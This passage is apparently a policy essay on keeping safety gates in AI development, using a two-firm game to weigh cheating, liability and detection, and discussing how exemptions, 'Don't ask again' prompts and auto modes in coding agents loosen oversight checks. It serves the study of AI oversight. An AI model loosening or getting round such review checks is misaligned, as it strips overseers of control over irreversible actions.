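Firms that compete for years may keep their gates without a law, because each can threaten to drop its own if the other does. In the two-firm game, a firm that secretly drops its gate earns 9 a round instead of 8 until its rival finds out and drops its gate too. After that, both earn 2 a round. If a round lasts a year and each firm values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for at least 19 years.

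This calculation is much too optimistic for a race to build powerful AI. If a few months of cheating can produce a permanent lead, the threat of retaliation will not deter it. Inspectors would have to detect cheating before it changed who was ahead. Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to break an agreement quietly is enormous (quoted in Quartz, 2026). For the same reason, it argued that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

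Embedded evaluators could help, because someone with an employee's access can see whether a training run has started. Anthropic has begun working with some. However, the race model suggests inspectors should be careful about what they publish. Confirming that a company has kept its safeguards makes its rivals less afraid to keep theirs, but revealing that two companies are nearly level could make both take more risks.

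Liability depends on detection too. If courts hold an ungated firm responsible for only one in four of the harms it causes, damages must be more than four times what the firm gains by not gating to change its behaviour. A firm also can't pay more than it owns. If it gains 1 by not gating and would go bankrupt after paying 3, the threat of liability works only if the chance of being held liable is above one in three, even if courts take everything the firm has. After a catastrophe, there may be no functioning court and nobody left to sue.

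Liability is most useful for harms like a deleted customer database, where the victim can identify the cause and the firm can afford to pay. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation, but argues that liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### Making exemptions visible and temporary

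Every gate needs some exemptions. A hospital under cyberattack, for example, may need a patch before anyone can approve it. The danger is that an exemption made for one emergency stays in force afterwards. A company that grants ten exemptions a month will have 240 in force after two years if none expire, but only about two or three at a time if each expires after a week.

Expiry works only if renewal takes some effort. An engineer should have to give a new reason, and someone else should approve it. With "Don't ask again", one click removes every later review. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules but leaves them in the user's settings, so they apply again when the user switches modes. Deleting them after a month without use would be safer.

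A company can also publish a log of its exemptions. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly is a simple version. A fuller log would record who approved each exemption, which actions it released, when it ends and what happened as a result. It should also record changes to the trigger, since narrowing its definition can release more actions than many individual exemptions. For a coding agent, the most useful number would be the share of irreversible commands that ran without any check. The number of exemption rules is a poor substitute because one rule for Python may release thousands of commands while another releases none.

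Publishing a log of exemptions can lead to more of them if rivals treat each one as permission to make their own. A company can reduce this risk by including each exemption's end date, so that rivals can see it is meant to be temporary.

Firms have less reason to drop the gate when review is less of a burden. If a better reviewer raised a gated firm's payoff by 1.5 in the two-firm game, the firm would get 9.5 or 2.5 with the gate, depending on the other firm's choice, compared with 9 or 2 without it. Neither firm would then need a law or a fine to make it keep the gate. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra computation that the classifier uses. That removes one small reason to switch it off, though most users probably gain more from the time they no longer spend on prompts.

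A developer deciding whether to train or release a powerful model would fall less far behind a rival if its safety tests took two weeks instead of three months. But faster tests won't reveal problems that appear only after months of use.
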